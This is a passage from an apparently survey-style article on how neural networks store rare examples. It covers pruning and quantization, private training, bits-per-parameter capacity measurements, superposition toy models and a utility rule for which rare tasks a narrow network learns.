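If rare examples need extra capacity, shrinking a network should reduce its accuracy on them first. Two ways to shrink a network are pruning, which sets some of its weights to zero, and quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 ImageNet networks at each of several pruning levels and compared them with 30 unpruned ones.

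| Compression | Test accuracy | Classes with a significant relative change | Test images with a changed majority prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 50% of weights pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 90% of weights pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 8-bit fixed-point quantization | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

At 90% pruning, accuracy fell by only four points, but the majority prediction changed for a tenth of the test images. The counts of significantly affected classes should be adjusted downward, because about 50 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would pass the 5% significance test by chance. Some classes improved relative to the average, but the losses were larger and concentrated in fewer classes.

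Hooker and colleagues conclude that pruning impairs accuracy on the long tail, but their own study of the affected images, those whose predictions changed, makes this less clear. They asked 85 people to examine 1,230 images, some affected and some not. The label was wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected images and 9% of the others, and 59% of the affected images showed several objects, compared with 40% of the others. Many of the affected images are ambiguous or hard, but that doesn't mean they are rare. Unpruned networks labeled only about 40% of them correctly, so a changed prediction isn't always a loss.

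### Private training

Differentially private training limits how much any single example can affect the trained network. The usual method caps the size of each example's gradient, which determines how that example changes the weights, and then adds random noise. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) cut the number of 8s in MNIST's training set from 5,851 to 500. Ordinary training still reached 97% accuracy on 8s and 99% on 2s, while private training reached 77% on 8s and 98% on 2s.

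A random batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s. The 8s also had larger gradients at first, with an average norm of 12 compared with less than 3 for common digits, so the cap shrank them more. Noise of the same strength then obscured what remained of their signal. Capping alone reduced accuracy on 8s only to 93%, so most of the loss in accuracy came from combining the cap with noise.

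This experiment shows the harm from rarity more than the harm from not memorizing, since 500 examples are far from a singleton. The formal guarantee was also too loose to rule out memorization. At the privacy level used, it would allow a single training image to raise its own chance of being labeled correctly from 0.2% to nearly 100%.

Private training also doesn't always reduce accuracy most for the rare group. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that it still worked well on reptiles, a relatively small class in a dataset of wildlife photographs. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) found that the minority group didn't always lose more accuracy on two census datasets, and suggests that the complexity of each group's data matters as well as the group's size. According to *SoK* (2023), a survey of fairness and privacy research,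 a private method called PATE affects groups less unequally at similar privacy levels. PATE trains several models on separate parts of the data and passes on only their votes, with noise added.

### Compressed language models

Recent work on language models tests whether compression removes rare knowledge first, but it doesn't measure memorization scores. Even a rare word or fact may occur in many training documents.

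Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, tested 27 models on 429 rare English words. After quantization to about 2.6 bits per weight, models with fewer than two billion parameters lost between 20% and 67% of their correct definitions. In all eight small models also tested on common words, the loss was greater for rare words, and the difference was significant in six. The models could often still put a word in a sentence when they could no longer define it. One that had correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song later wrote of taking "a dirge through Europe". Models with more than about three billion parameters mostly kept their correct definitions, and a common 4-bit format did little damage to any model with at least one billion.

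*ACE-Compression* (2026) similarly found that compression usually damages specialized long-tail knowledge more than broad academic knowledge. The gap was modest under quantization and wider under pruning.

In contrast, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, found that compressed models lost a larger fraction of their original accuracy on popular subjects than on obscure ones, though they remained most accurate on popular subjects. They applied 11 compression methods to three models with eight or nine billion parameters and asked questions about people and things of varying popularity. Under one form of pruning, the percentage of original accuracy that models kept was 23 to 40 points higher on obscure subjects than overall.

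Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, attribute this to measuring the popularity of the subject instead of the answer. A question about an obscure person's profession may have a common answer, such as "politician". They damaged eight models in seven ways, including pruning and quantization, and tracked questions that the intact models had answered correctly. The damaged models tended to lose facts with rarer answers first, with rank correlations between answer frequency and survival of about 0.4. For capital cities, the capital's frequency predicted survival when they held the country's frequency constant, but the country's frequency had no consistent effect when they held the capital's constant.

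They also object that Wu and colleagues didn't restrict the comparison to facts the original model knew. That objection is weaker, because Wu and colleagues separately counted losses among answers that had been correct. After mild pruning of its layers, one model lost 19% of its correct answers about obscure subjects and 38% to 40% of those about other subjects. The pattern was less consistent on a second set of questions. Answer frequency could plausibly explain the disagreement, but Wang and Bagci separated it from subject frequency only for capitals, and nobody has repeated that test on the questions that produced the opposite result.

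## How much can a network store?

Feldman's theory assumes unlimited storage, but a real network has a fixed number of parameters, which limits how many rare examples it can memorize. In the most favorable experiments, language models store two to four bits per parameter. At that rate, a large model can memorize only a tiny part of its training data.

### Counting bits with random strings

Storage in bits is easiest to measure with random strings, because neither general knowledge nor other strings help to predict them. Morris and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on strings of 64 tokens, with each token chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so each string carries 704. If the trained model can compress a string to 100 bits, it must store the other 604. The total amount stored is the sum of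 these savings over all the training strings.

The total amount of information stored rose with the number of strings until it reached a ceiling. A model with 6.9 million parameters leveled off at about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 complete strings. Across models with roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters, the ceiling was about 3.6 bits per parameter, with a range of 2.9 to 3.9. These figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the most compact way to store the data. Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

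On real text, the amount stored about individual passages also rose until the model was full, but then fell as the model learned patterns that many passages share. One explanation Morris and colleagues mention is that a full model can fit more passages only by sharing information between them.

The full study included models from 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, but the evidence about capacity in the larger ones is indirect. Morris and colleagues used capacity and dataset size to predict how well an observer could tell training passages from unseen ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. They then trained models with 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters to test these predictions. Predictions of 0.55 and 0.95 were accurate to within 0.03, but where they predicted 0.75, the observed scores were 0.66 and 0.71.

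### Capacity compared with the training data

Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Spread evenly over the training data, that capacity is about 0.002 bits per token, or 0.1 bits for a 50-token passage, which is far too little to reproduce the passage. If the model can recite any passages, its storage must be concentrated on a small part of the data.

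Suppose reciting a 100-token passage takes 200 bits of storage beyond general knowledge. The model would be full after 144 million passages, which make up about 0.1% of its training tokens, even if it stored nothing else. In practice it could hold fewer, because the same parameters also store grammar, common facts and reasoning skills.

### Why the figures differ

Other experiments have produced figures from below 1 to almost 4 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on the biographies of invented people. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* used short equations with random answers. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, again used random strings, but also measured LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights trained on top of a frozen model.

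| What the network stored | Conditions | Bits per trained parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings | Whole model, trained from scratch | 3.5–3.8 |
| Random strings | Whole model, already trained on text | 3.95 |
| Random strings | LoRA adapters on that model | 2.0–3.4 |
| Invented biographies | Each fact seen 1,000 times | 2 |
| Invented biographies | Each fact seen 100 times | 1 |
| Random answers to equations | Small transformers | 0.8 |

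Part of the difference comes from what counts as a stored bit. Every token counts in the random strings, but only the facts count in the biographies. These facts, such as birth date, university and employer, are chosen at random from fixed lists and amount to about 48 bits per person. Their wording varies, and the model must still learn to link each fact to the right name. In the equation experiment, only the answer counts, which is about seven bits, although the network must also tell thousands of similar equations apart. None of these experiments applied several counting rules to the same model, so the size of this effect is unknown.

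Measured capacity also depends on how long the model is trained. When Tan and colleagues trained all the weights of one small model, it stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps and 3.95 after 256,000, and the figure was still rising slowly. A measurement from a short run therefore partly reflects how fast the model learns.

Measured capacity also depends on where the trained parameters are. A transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Adapters of nearly equal size stored 3.06 bits per parameter in the feed-forward parts and 2.03 in the attention parts. An adapter on an untrained network stored only 0.71, because that network's output scale kept it from giving any token a probability above about 2%. Adding a single trainable number to rescale the output raised the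 figure to 3.23. A low measurement can therefore reflect a limit on the network's output rather than on how much it can store.

*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) measures capacity by the smallest width at which a transformer memorizes N items perfectly, instead of by the single ratio. This width grew only logarithmically with N over the range tested. It can't keep growing this slowly for arbitrary items with a fixed vocabulary, because the number of bits to store grows in proportion to N.

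### Storage for rare facts

Allen-Zhu and Li treat 1 bit per parameter, down from 2, as the rate at which models store rare knowledge. However, every fact appeared equally often in a given model's training data, so the models with 100 exposures per fact were also trained less overall.

A second experiment shows more directly how other training data affect the storage of rare facts. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the useful biographies with junk text that made up seven-eighths of the training tokens. The model's capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20, while its capacity for facts seen 1,000 times fell by a factor of only 1.3. When they put a special token at the start of every useful passage, the 20-fold loss shrank to twofold.

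How much a network stores also depends on the training method. Tan and colleagues trained the same adapter in two ways on tasks with planted secrets, random numbers that appeared only in the answers. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce given answers, stored 92% of the bits in two-digit secrets, while a reinforcement learning method called GRPO stored none. GRPO rewards correct answers among those the model itself produces, and the model almost never produced a secret by chance.

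### Having room to memorize

A network with enough capacity to memorize its training set may still learn the general rule first. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* examines this with division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. In grokking, a network fits its training data long before it does well on new data.

The time needed to memorize random answers rose steeply with the share of the network's capacity they filled. The fitted curve gives about 37 passes through the data when the answers fill a tenth of capacity, and about 3,100 when they fill half. Some small networks had room for the whole division table they trained on, but they learned to divide without memorizing it first, because learning the rule was faster. A network therefore doesn't have to run out of space before it generalizes. Larger networks memorized faster and generalized only later, a pattern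 called grokking.

### Learning a rule along with its exceptions

English speakers need both the rule that turns "jump" into "jumped" and the exception that turns "go" into "went". In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) work out when one network can learn both rules and exceptions.

In Farné and colleagues' model, each input is a random point in d dimensions with a label of +1 or −1. For most training examples, a hidden rule sets the label according to which side of a certain plane the point lies on. The remaining fraction ε are "facts", whose labels are chosen by coin flip. The training data doesn't mark which examples are facts, so during training they look just like label noise. The researchers test the learner on applying the rule to new inputs and on recalling the facts. Unlike memorizing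 a singleton in Feldman's theory, memorizing a fact here doesn't help with any new input.

A linear classifier does badly on this combined test because it separates the labels with a single plane. If that plane matches the rule, the classifier gets only half of the facts right. Moving the plane to fit more facts makes it fit the rule less well.

Farné and colleagues compare this with kernel methods, which can behave like an extremely wide network whose first layer stays random. A kernel method predicts a label by comparing the new input with every training input. In their analysis, a simple similarity function can stand in for many others:

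$$K(\rho)=\mu_1^2\,\rho+\mu_\star^2\,\rho^2.$$

The overlap between two inputs, ρ, is about 1 when an input is compared with itself and around 1/√d when the inputs are different. With d = 10,000, different inputs typically have ρ ≈ 0.01 and ρ² ≈ 0.0001, so the squared term matters almost only when the input is a training example. The linear term carries the rule, while the squared term can correct the label of one fact with hardly any effect on other inputs. The extra parameters thus let the method store exceptions without disturbing the rule.

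The balance between the two terms determines how well this works. For training with squared error, the ideal balance is

$$\frac{\mu_\star^2}{\mu_1^2}=\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2}-1,$$

which is about 0.94 when 10% of the examples are facts and 5.3 when half are. At this balance, the method recalls every fact and also reaches the lowest error on the rule that any kernel in this family can achieve. If the squared term is weaker, reaching that error requires a penalty on large weights, which makes the method forget some facts. If the squared term is stronger, the method recalls every fact but learns the rule less well.

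With 10% facts and about 2.2 examples per dimension, the kernel method's lowest error on the rule is 20.8%, compared with 20.1% for the best possible predictor. The gap widens with more data, as a hundredfold increase eventually cuts the kernel method's error only tenfold but the best predictor's a hundredfold. This disadvantage applies at every penalty strength, so giving up on memorizing the facts doesn't remove it. Whether some other network can memorize the facts and also learn at the faster rate is an open question.

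Farné and colleagues also built a version from CIFAR-10 photographs, in which cats and dogs followed the rule and 1,228 automobiles had random labels. They froze all but the last layer of each network and refitted that layer with penalties of different strengths. The penalty that worked best on new cats and dogs left many automobile labels wrong in a two-layer network with random, untrained weights, but all of them correct in a trained four-layer network. This task is easier than the theoretical one in one respect, since a network can distinguish automobiles from cats and dogs.

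### The cost of repeated data

Memorization can take a language model's resources away from general skills. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) provided early evidence of this in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*. They trained models on 100 billion tokens, usually with 90% unique text and 10% repeats of a much smaller sample. When the sample was 0.1% of the total and appeared 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters performed almost as poorly on new text as a normally trained one with 340 million.

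The damage was greatest at intermediate amounts of repetition. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that a large sample repeated a few times is too big to memorize, while a tiny sample repeated very often takes little capacity. Between these extremes, they think, the model can memorize the sample but uses much of its capacity to do so. Their explanation is supported by the fact that the damage peaked at about the point where the model's loss on the repeated text approached zero.

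Later capacity measurements allow a rough check of this explanation. If memorizing each token takes four bits, the repeated sample of 100 million tokens needs 400 million bits. That is about 14% of the model's capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter, but half of its capacity at the 1 bit per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured after 100 exposures. The explanation is therefore plausible, but it depends on which capacity figure applies.

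Memorization may do harm beyond using up capacity. When only 3% of the training tokens were repeats, the worst amount of repetition reduced the model's effective size by at most 15% on ordinary text, but by up to a factor of three on a test of copying a paragraph that had already appeared several times. The repeats also disproportionately weakened induction heads, the attention components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help copy what followed it. Copying works on any text, so memorizing the repeated sample seems to have damaged a general skill.

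### Inferring a model's size from rare facts

If larger models know more rare facts, it might be possible to estimate a model's size from its factual knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested this idea with 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity, such as when an institution was founded or what a little-known researcher works on. Across 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. When each model's size was estimated from its accuracy, using the trend in the other 92, the estimate was within a factor of two for 72% of the models.

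Li then applied the fitted line to closed models, whose developers don't publish their sizes. In the current version of the paper, Li estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

Storage limits alone barely constrain these sizes. At nine bits per answer, Li's figure for a founding year, all 1,400 answers take 12,600 bits, which about 6,300 parameters could hold at two bits each. The estimates depend on the assumption that rare knowledge increases with size at the same rate in closed models as in open ones.

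These estimates also depend on scoring choices. The first version of Li's paper estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. In *Sanity Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) found that Li's code raised negative scores to zero at each level of difficulty, although the paper said otherwise. This mostly helped small models, which guessed wrong more often. They also flagged 9.4% of the questions as ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems reduced the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, which they don't consider reliable either. Li agreed that the method couldn't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models, and later removed the penalty for wrong answers and many of the faulty questions.

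The line is also poorly supported where the largest closed models lie, because very few open models have a trillion parameters or more. A model that declines to answer gets the same score as one that lacks the knowledge. Estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus fell from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8, a drop Li attributes to more frequent refusals.

A more secure result is that, among open models of the same size, newer ones didn't know measurably more rare facts than older ones, even though small models have improved greatly at reasoning. Sturb and LawrenceC tested this result, as it appeared in the first version, in several ways, and it held each time.

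Li's data also suggest that each fact needs its own repetitions in the training text. For entities with Wikipedia pages in at least 16 languages, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47% of the time. For entities with pages in at most five languages, the figures were 30% and 26%. Li's explanation is that text about a famous bridge repeats its name constantly but seldom mentions the year it opened.

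## How do rare features and single examples share the same space?

A network's parameters limit how many bits it can store. The width of a layer sets a separate limit, because a layer with m neurons has room for only m perpendicular directions. A layer can store more than m features if their directions overlap (superposition), and this works best when each feature is rarely active. Very small networks can also store single training examples in overlapping directions.

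### A small model of superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a network to compress a list of n numbers into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then restore the list. Each number in the list is the value of one feature. It is usually zero, which means that the feature is absent, and otherwise random between 0 and 1. For an input x, the network's output is

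$$x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx+b).$$

Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i. Multiplying x by W compresses the input by adding up the directions of the active features, each scaled by its value. Multiplying this compressed input by Wᵀ gives a reading for each feature, which measures how far the compressed input points in that feature's direction. The bias b shifts each reading by a constant, and ReLU replaces negative readings with zero. Training minimizes the squared difference between x′ and x, with more weight on the more important features.

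Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When all five features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and did not store the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored the four most important as two antipodal pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. In similar experiments without the ReLU, the network never stored more features than it had dimensions.

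### Why rarity makes overlap cheap

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, two features stored in one dimension. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The network stores the first feature as +1 and the second as −1, so a positive number means the first is active and a negative number means the second is. This fails only when both are active, because the sum is then 0, the same as when neither is active.

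This happens with probability p² and produces two errors, so the expected squared error is 2p². If the network stored one feature perfectly and always output zero for the other, the error would be p. For features active 1% of the time, sharing the dimension therefore reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002. This reduction requires the ReLU, because the best linear readout leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are.

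With more features, a single active feature can also cause false readings for absent ones, which is interference in the activations. When feature i alone is active with value 1, feature j gets the reading Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ. The ReLU sets negative readings to zero, so they cause no error. In a pentagon of unit vectors, the two directions farthest from the active one get readings of −0.81 before the bias, and the two nearest get +0.31. A negative bias can remove the positive readings too, but it also shrinks the readings of active features.

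These corrections work well for inputs with one active feature, and when features are rare, few inputs have more than one. If five independent features are each active 10% of the time, about 8% of inputs contain two or more of them. If each is active 1% of the time, only about 0.1% do.

Some combinations of features are impossible to recover by any method. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with red, green and blue as three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. Equal amounts of all three cancel, so a dark red (1/3, 0, 0) lands on the same point as a salmon (1, 2/3, 2/3). If at most two of the three colors are ever present, each point corresponds to only one color.

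### Fractions of a dimension

Elhage and colleagues measure how much of a dimension a feature has to itself with its dimensionality, which is algebraically the same as the capacity that Scherlis and colleagues defined. For unit vectors, the numerator of that formula is 1, and the denominator adds up the feature's squared overlaps with all the features, including itself. In an antipodal pair, the denominator is 1 + 1, so each feature gets 1/2 of a dimension. In a pentagon, it is

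$$1+2\cos^2 72^\circ+2\cos^2 144^\circ=2.5,$$

so each feature gets 2/5, and the five together use up the two available dimensions.

When Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 30 dimensions on 400 equally important features, the features' dimensionalities clustered at fractions such as 2/3 for triangles and 3/4 for tetrahedra. The network had split its 30 dimensions into small groups, with no interference between groups. The researchers suspect this tidy structure is partly specific to the toy model. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) finds that trained toy models use nearly all their capacity.

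### When some features are rarer than others

A network can fit more features when all of them become rarer, but making one feature rarer than the others can cause the network to drop it. Elhage and colleagues started with five features whose directions formed a pentagon, each active 5% of the time, then varied the frequency of one. As it became rarer, the other four directions moved toward it and left it less space. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution changed abruptly: the other four features formed two antipodal pairs, and the fifth was no longer represented.

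The arrangement of features also depends on which ones occur together. In these toy models, features that always occurred together tended to be at right angles, while features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions.

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, studied the same kind of model with 10,000 features. In narrow models, some features had almost no representation, even when all were equally frequent and important. Leaving a feature out costs a fixed amount of error, whereas the cost of storing it comes from interference and falls as the model gets wider. All the features get a direction once the width passes a critical value of roughly

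$$m^*\sim E\log\frac{n}{E},$$

where E is the average number of active features per input. For E = 50 and n = 10,000, this is about 265, up to a constant factor.

When features differ in frequency, the most frequent are represented first and the rarest last, so representing all of them takes a wider model. The frequent features also get a larger share of the dimensions and suffer less interference. Guo and colleagues consider only moderate differences in frequency. In one of their main examples, the most common feature is about six times as frequent as the rarest, whereas under Zipf's law it would be 10,000 times as frequent. Their model also assumes unlimited data, so it can't show what happens when a feature appears in only one training example.

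### Single examples as features

A language model could in principle memorize passages by using a separate neuron to detect each one, but this would use up neurons quickly. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, point out that memorized passages are well suited to superposition because the model never has to continue two of them at once. They tested how a network stores single examples by training the toy model on limited datasets.

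Henighan and colleagues used inputs with 10,000 features, each absent 99.9% of the time, and a network with two dimensions. An average input therefore had ten active features, and two inputs had about a 1% chance of sharing an active feature. They rescaled every input to length 1 and varied the number of training examples, T.

With small training sets, the directions of the 10,000 features formed a messy scatter, but the T compressed training examples lay at the corners of a regular polygon. The network represented each example as if it were a feature, which Henighan and colleagues call a data-point feature. Applied to examples, the dimensionality formula gives each one 2/T of a dimension, which is 2/5 for five examples and 0.02 for 100.

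A network can tell 100 examples apart in a plane, even though neighboring examples point in directions only 3.6 degrees apart. An example's reading in its neighbor's direction is 99.8% as large as in its own, but the network can subtract almost all of the reading with negative biases and use long vectors to magnify the small difference that remains. With exact arithmetic, this would work for any number of examples whose input vectors are at right angles to each other.

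With large training sets, the network instead learned roughly five of the 10,000 features, arranged in a pentagon, and largely ignored the rest. Each of the five had a dimensionality somewhat below 2/5, because the thousands of ignored features still had small vectors that added to the denominator. These general features apply to any input that contains them. The data-point features were of little use on new inputs, which rarely shared anything with the memorized ones. Singletons in Feldman's theory, by contrast, can help with later inputs from the same subpopulation.

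### Double descent and its replications

Between the two regimes, error on new inputs rose before it fell again, a pattern called double descent. This pattern often appears with noisy labels, but here the target was the input itself. Henighan and colleagues attribute the effect to the unavoidable error from compressing 10,000 features into two dimensions. They also found double descent in networks with more dimensions, where over some ranges a larger network or more data increased the test loss.

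Test loss in the two-dimensional experiment peaked at about 1.01, only slightly above the loss of a network that always outputs zeros. That loss is exactly 1, because every input has length 1. Even the networks that had learned general features could do little better than 1, since five features make up a tiny part of an average input.

The independent researcher Adam Jermyn repeated the experiment and found the same three regimes, but with different numbers:

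| | Henighan and colleagues | Jermyn |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate regime begins | T ≈ 700 | T ≈ 100 |
| General features appear | T ≈ 5,000 | T ≈ 20,000 |
| Highest test loss | about 1.01 | up to 5,000 |

Neither side could explain the differences, though Henighan and colleagues suspect that some training setting differed. Marius Hobbhahn also found double descent with a tenth as many features, each ten times as frequent. It appeared again when he used other loss functions and when he added an extra ReLU between the layers. The general pattern is therefore well supported, though the exact dataset sizes are not.

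A later correction in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) reports that the intermediate regime was an artifact of poor optimization, and optimization is especially difficult with so few dimensions. After trying many learning rates, the researchers found that memorizing gave the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples. Beyond about 1,000 examples, the memorizing networks gradually shifted from storing single examples to storing clusters of examples that share features.

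The original networks therefore switched to general features long before those features became the best way to fit the training set. The correction compares training losses, so it does not show whether better-trained networks would have the same peak in test loss.

### How often a feature or an example must appear

Jermyn also tested what determines the dataset size at which general features appear, and found that it depends on how often the features occur. Across networks trained on features of very different frequencies, general features appeared once the training set contained each feature about ten times. Changing the training penalty on large weights made no difference, although a stronger penalty should have made general features appear sooner if it was causing the network to run out of room for data-point features.

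The pattern was less clear in networks with more dimensions. The later correction also suggests that the number ten depends on the training procedure and isn't a general threshold for how many examples a network needs, because 500,000 examples would contain each feature about 500 times.

In another experiment, Jermyn repeated one example in a training set of 30,000. Two or three copies had no visible effect. With five copies, the network stored the example in place of one of its five general features.

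A rough calculation suggests why so few copies were enough. Each of the 30,000 training examples has a squared length of 1, so the total squared length is 30,000, or about 3 for each of the 10,000 features. Storing an average feature can therefore remove about 3 units of training error, while storing an example that appears five times can remove about 5. The comparison isn't exact, because the five features a network stores are probably above average, but it shows how a repeated example can compete with a feature that occurs in about 30 different examples. The feature makes up only a small part of each example.

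### How many features can a layer hold?

A layer can fit many more directions if they only have to be nearly, rather than exactly, at right angles. The number of such directions can grow exponentially with the layer's width, so the main limit is how many features are active at once. This limit depends on how the network reads the features back and whether it has to do so correctly for every possible combination of active features.

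*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) considers a single linear readout that has to recover every combination of up to k active features out of n. It proves that the required width grows almost in proportion to k², because k small overlaps can all push a reading in the same direction, so each has to be smaller than the permitted error divided by k. Nonlinear methods that search for the sparsest explanation need a width of only about k log(n/k). Adding a bias and a nonlinear function such as ReLU to the linear readout leaves most of the disadvantage.

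Worst cases are unusual, however, because interference from different features normally cancels in part. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, shows that for random directions and a fixed set of k active features, a linear readout works with probability at least 1 − δ if

$$m\ge\frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta},$$

where ε is the permitted error and there is no other noise. Suppose there are a million features, 20 of them are active with value 1, and the readout only has to tell active features from absent ones, so ε = 0.5. A width of about 3,060 is then enough for a 99% chance that every reading is right. Doubling the number of active features doubles this width, whereas in the worst case it nearly quadruples it.

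Ivanitskiy and colleagues obtain similar results for the toy model's own readout, although they ask only which features are active, not how strongly. In a layer of width m with n features, the readout can handle on the order of m/log n active features when inputs are random. If it has to work for every combination of active features, the limit is on the order of √m, even with the best-spaced directions. Ignoring constants, a layer of width 4,096 with a million features could handle about 300 active features in the random case and 64 in the worst case.

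Superposition saves dimensions but not parameters, so the limits on bits per parameter still apply. In the toy model, each additional feature needs its own bias and one weight per dimension of the layer, so a million features in a layer of width 4,096 would take about four billion weights.

Representing features is also easier than computing with them. Shi and colleagues describe a limit on networks that must be able to compute any chosen list of outputs of the form "feature A and feature B are both active". With a fixed number of layers and fixed precision per parameter, such a network of width m can compute at most on the order of m²/log m outputs, even though a layer of that width can represent exponentially many features.

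### Superposition in language models

The most direct comparison between the toy model and language models is how their loss falls as they get wider. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses the toy model to study two regimes. In weak superposition, the network stores only the most frequent features, and its loss depends on how often the missing ones occur. If a feature's frequency is proportional to 1/rank¹·², doubling the width should reduce this loss by only about 13%.

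In strong superposition, every feature has a direction, and the loss comes from interference between features. The average squared overlap between directions is about 1/m, where m is the width, so doubling the width roughly halves the loss. This scaling held for a wide range of frequency distributions, though frequent features still had longer vectors and smaller overlaps than rare ones.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and studied the final layer, which converts activations into token probabilities. The directions for different tokens overlapped about as much as the theory predicts. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell in proportion to 1/m raised to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted power of 1.

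These results are good evidence for superposition in the final layer, but weaker evidence that superposition causes models to improve with size. Wider models in these families also tend to be deeper, and Liu and colleagues' toy model leaves out the layers that process text. Shi and colleagues note that the analysis didn't measure intermediate layers and that matching exponents don't identify a mechanism. A token is also a much simpler feature than an obscure fact or a memorized passage.

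Estimates of how many features a language model holds depend on similar simplifications. *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) calculates that Pythia-410M, a small open model, can hold about 27 features per dimension if every feature is active on 0.8% of inputs. Real features differ greatly in frequency, and the toy models suggest that rare ones would get much less than an equal share.

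Researchers choose the features in a toy model and can read their directions from the weights, but in a language model they have to infer both, for example with sparse autoencoders. Some concepts occupy several dimensions or lie along curves, so they don't fit the assumption of one direction per feature. A neuron can respond to several unrelated things even when there is enough room for every feature to have its own dimension, so such responses don't prove superposition.

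The evidence for data-point features is weaker still, since it comes only from toy models. Henighan and colleagues call their account of memorization naive and leave open whether it applies to real models. Their training examples were random and had almost nothing in common, whereas a passage of text shares words, grammar and subject matter with many others. A language model can therefore reproduce much of a memorized passage using general features, and might need to store only the details that those features don't predict.

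## What decides which rare tasks a network learns?

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, study networks that train on a mixture of common and rare tasks and are too narrow to represent every feature. In their model, which features a network keeps depends on how often a task occurs and how much each feature reduces the loss on that task. They also find that a small network can lose what it learned from a rare task before training reaches more examples of that task.

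### The utility rule

Huang and colleagues trained a small network on 32 tasks of different frequencies. The input is a list of 1,024 random numbers, and each task requires the network to output certain features of that list. Each feature has a weight, the error the network makes on the task if it leaves the feature out. No two tasks share a feature. One shared layer compresses the input to N numbers, and a separate readout for each task computes the output from them. Because the network is linear, it can't use superposition, so the shared layer has room for only N features.

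The utility of feature j of task k is

$$u_{k,j}=\pi_k\lambda_{k,j},$$

where πₖ is the share of training examples that come from task k and λₖ,ⱼ is the feature's weight. The average loss is the sum of the utilities of all the features left out. The network therefore reaches its lowest loss by keeping the N features with the largest utilities.

Suppose a common task supplies 99.75% of the examples and a rare task supplies the other 0.25%, and feature j of each task has weight 1/j².

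| Feature | Utility | Width needed to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Common task, 1st | 0.9975 | 1 |
| Common task, 19th | 0.00276 | 19 |
| Rare task, 1st | 0.00250 | 20 |
| Common task, 20th | 0.00249 | 21 |
| Common task, 39th | 0.00066 | 40 |
| Rare task, 2nd | 0.00063 | 41 |

At its lowest loss, a network of width 19 keeps none of the rare task's features, however much data it trains on. At width 20, it keeps the rare task's first feature, which removes 61% of that task's error. The common task's 20th feature would remove only 0.15% of the common task's error, but the common task occurs 399 times as often, so the two features have almost the same utility.

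The width-19 network can do the rare task, since it could remove 97% of the error if it trained on that task alone. But on the mixture, using even one dimension for the rare task would raise its average loss. With these weights, a task that is four times as rare needs a network about twice as wide.

The order in which a network learns tasks depends on more than their frequency. When Huang and colleagues gave rare tasks weights that fell off more slowly, networks learned some features of those tasks before the minor features of more common tasks.

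The trained networks closely matched the rule. A small network might also lag because it hasn't trained long enough, so Huang and colleagues extended training from 100,000 steps to a million at six widths. Performance on the tasks that the rule excluded did not improve.

### How common tasks erase rare ones

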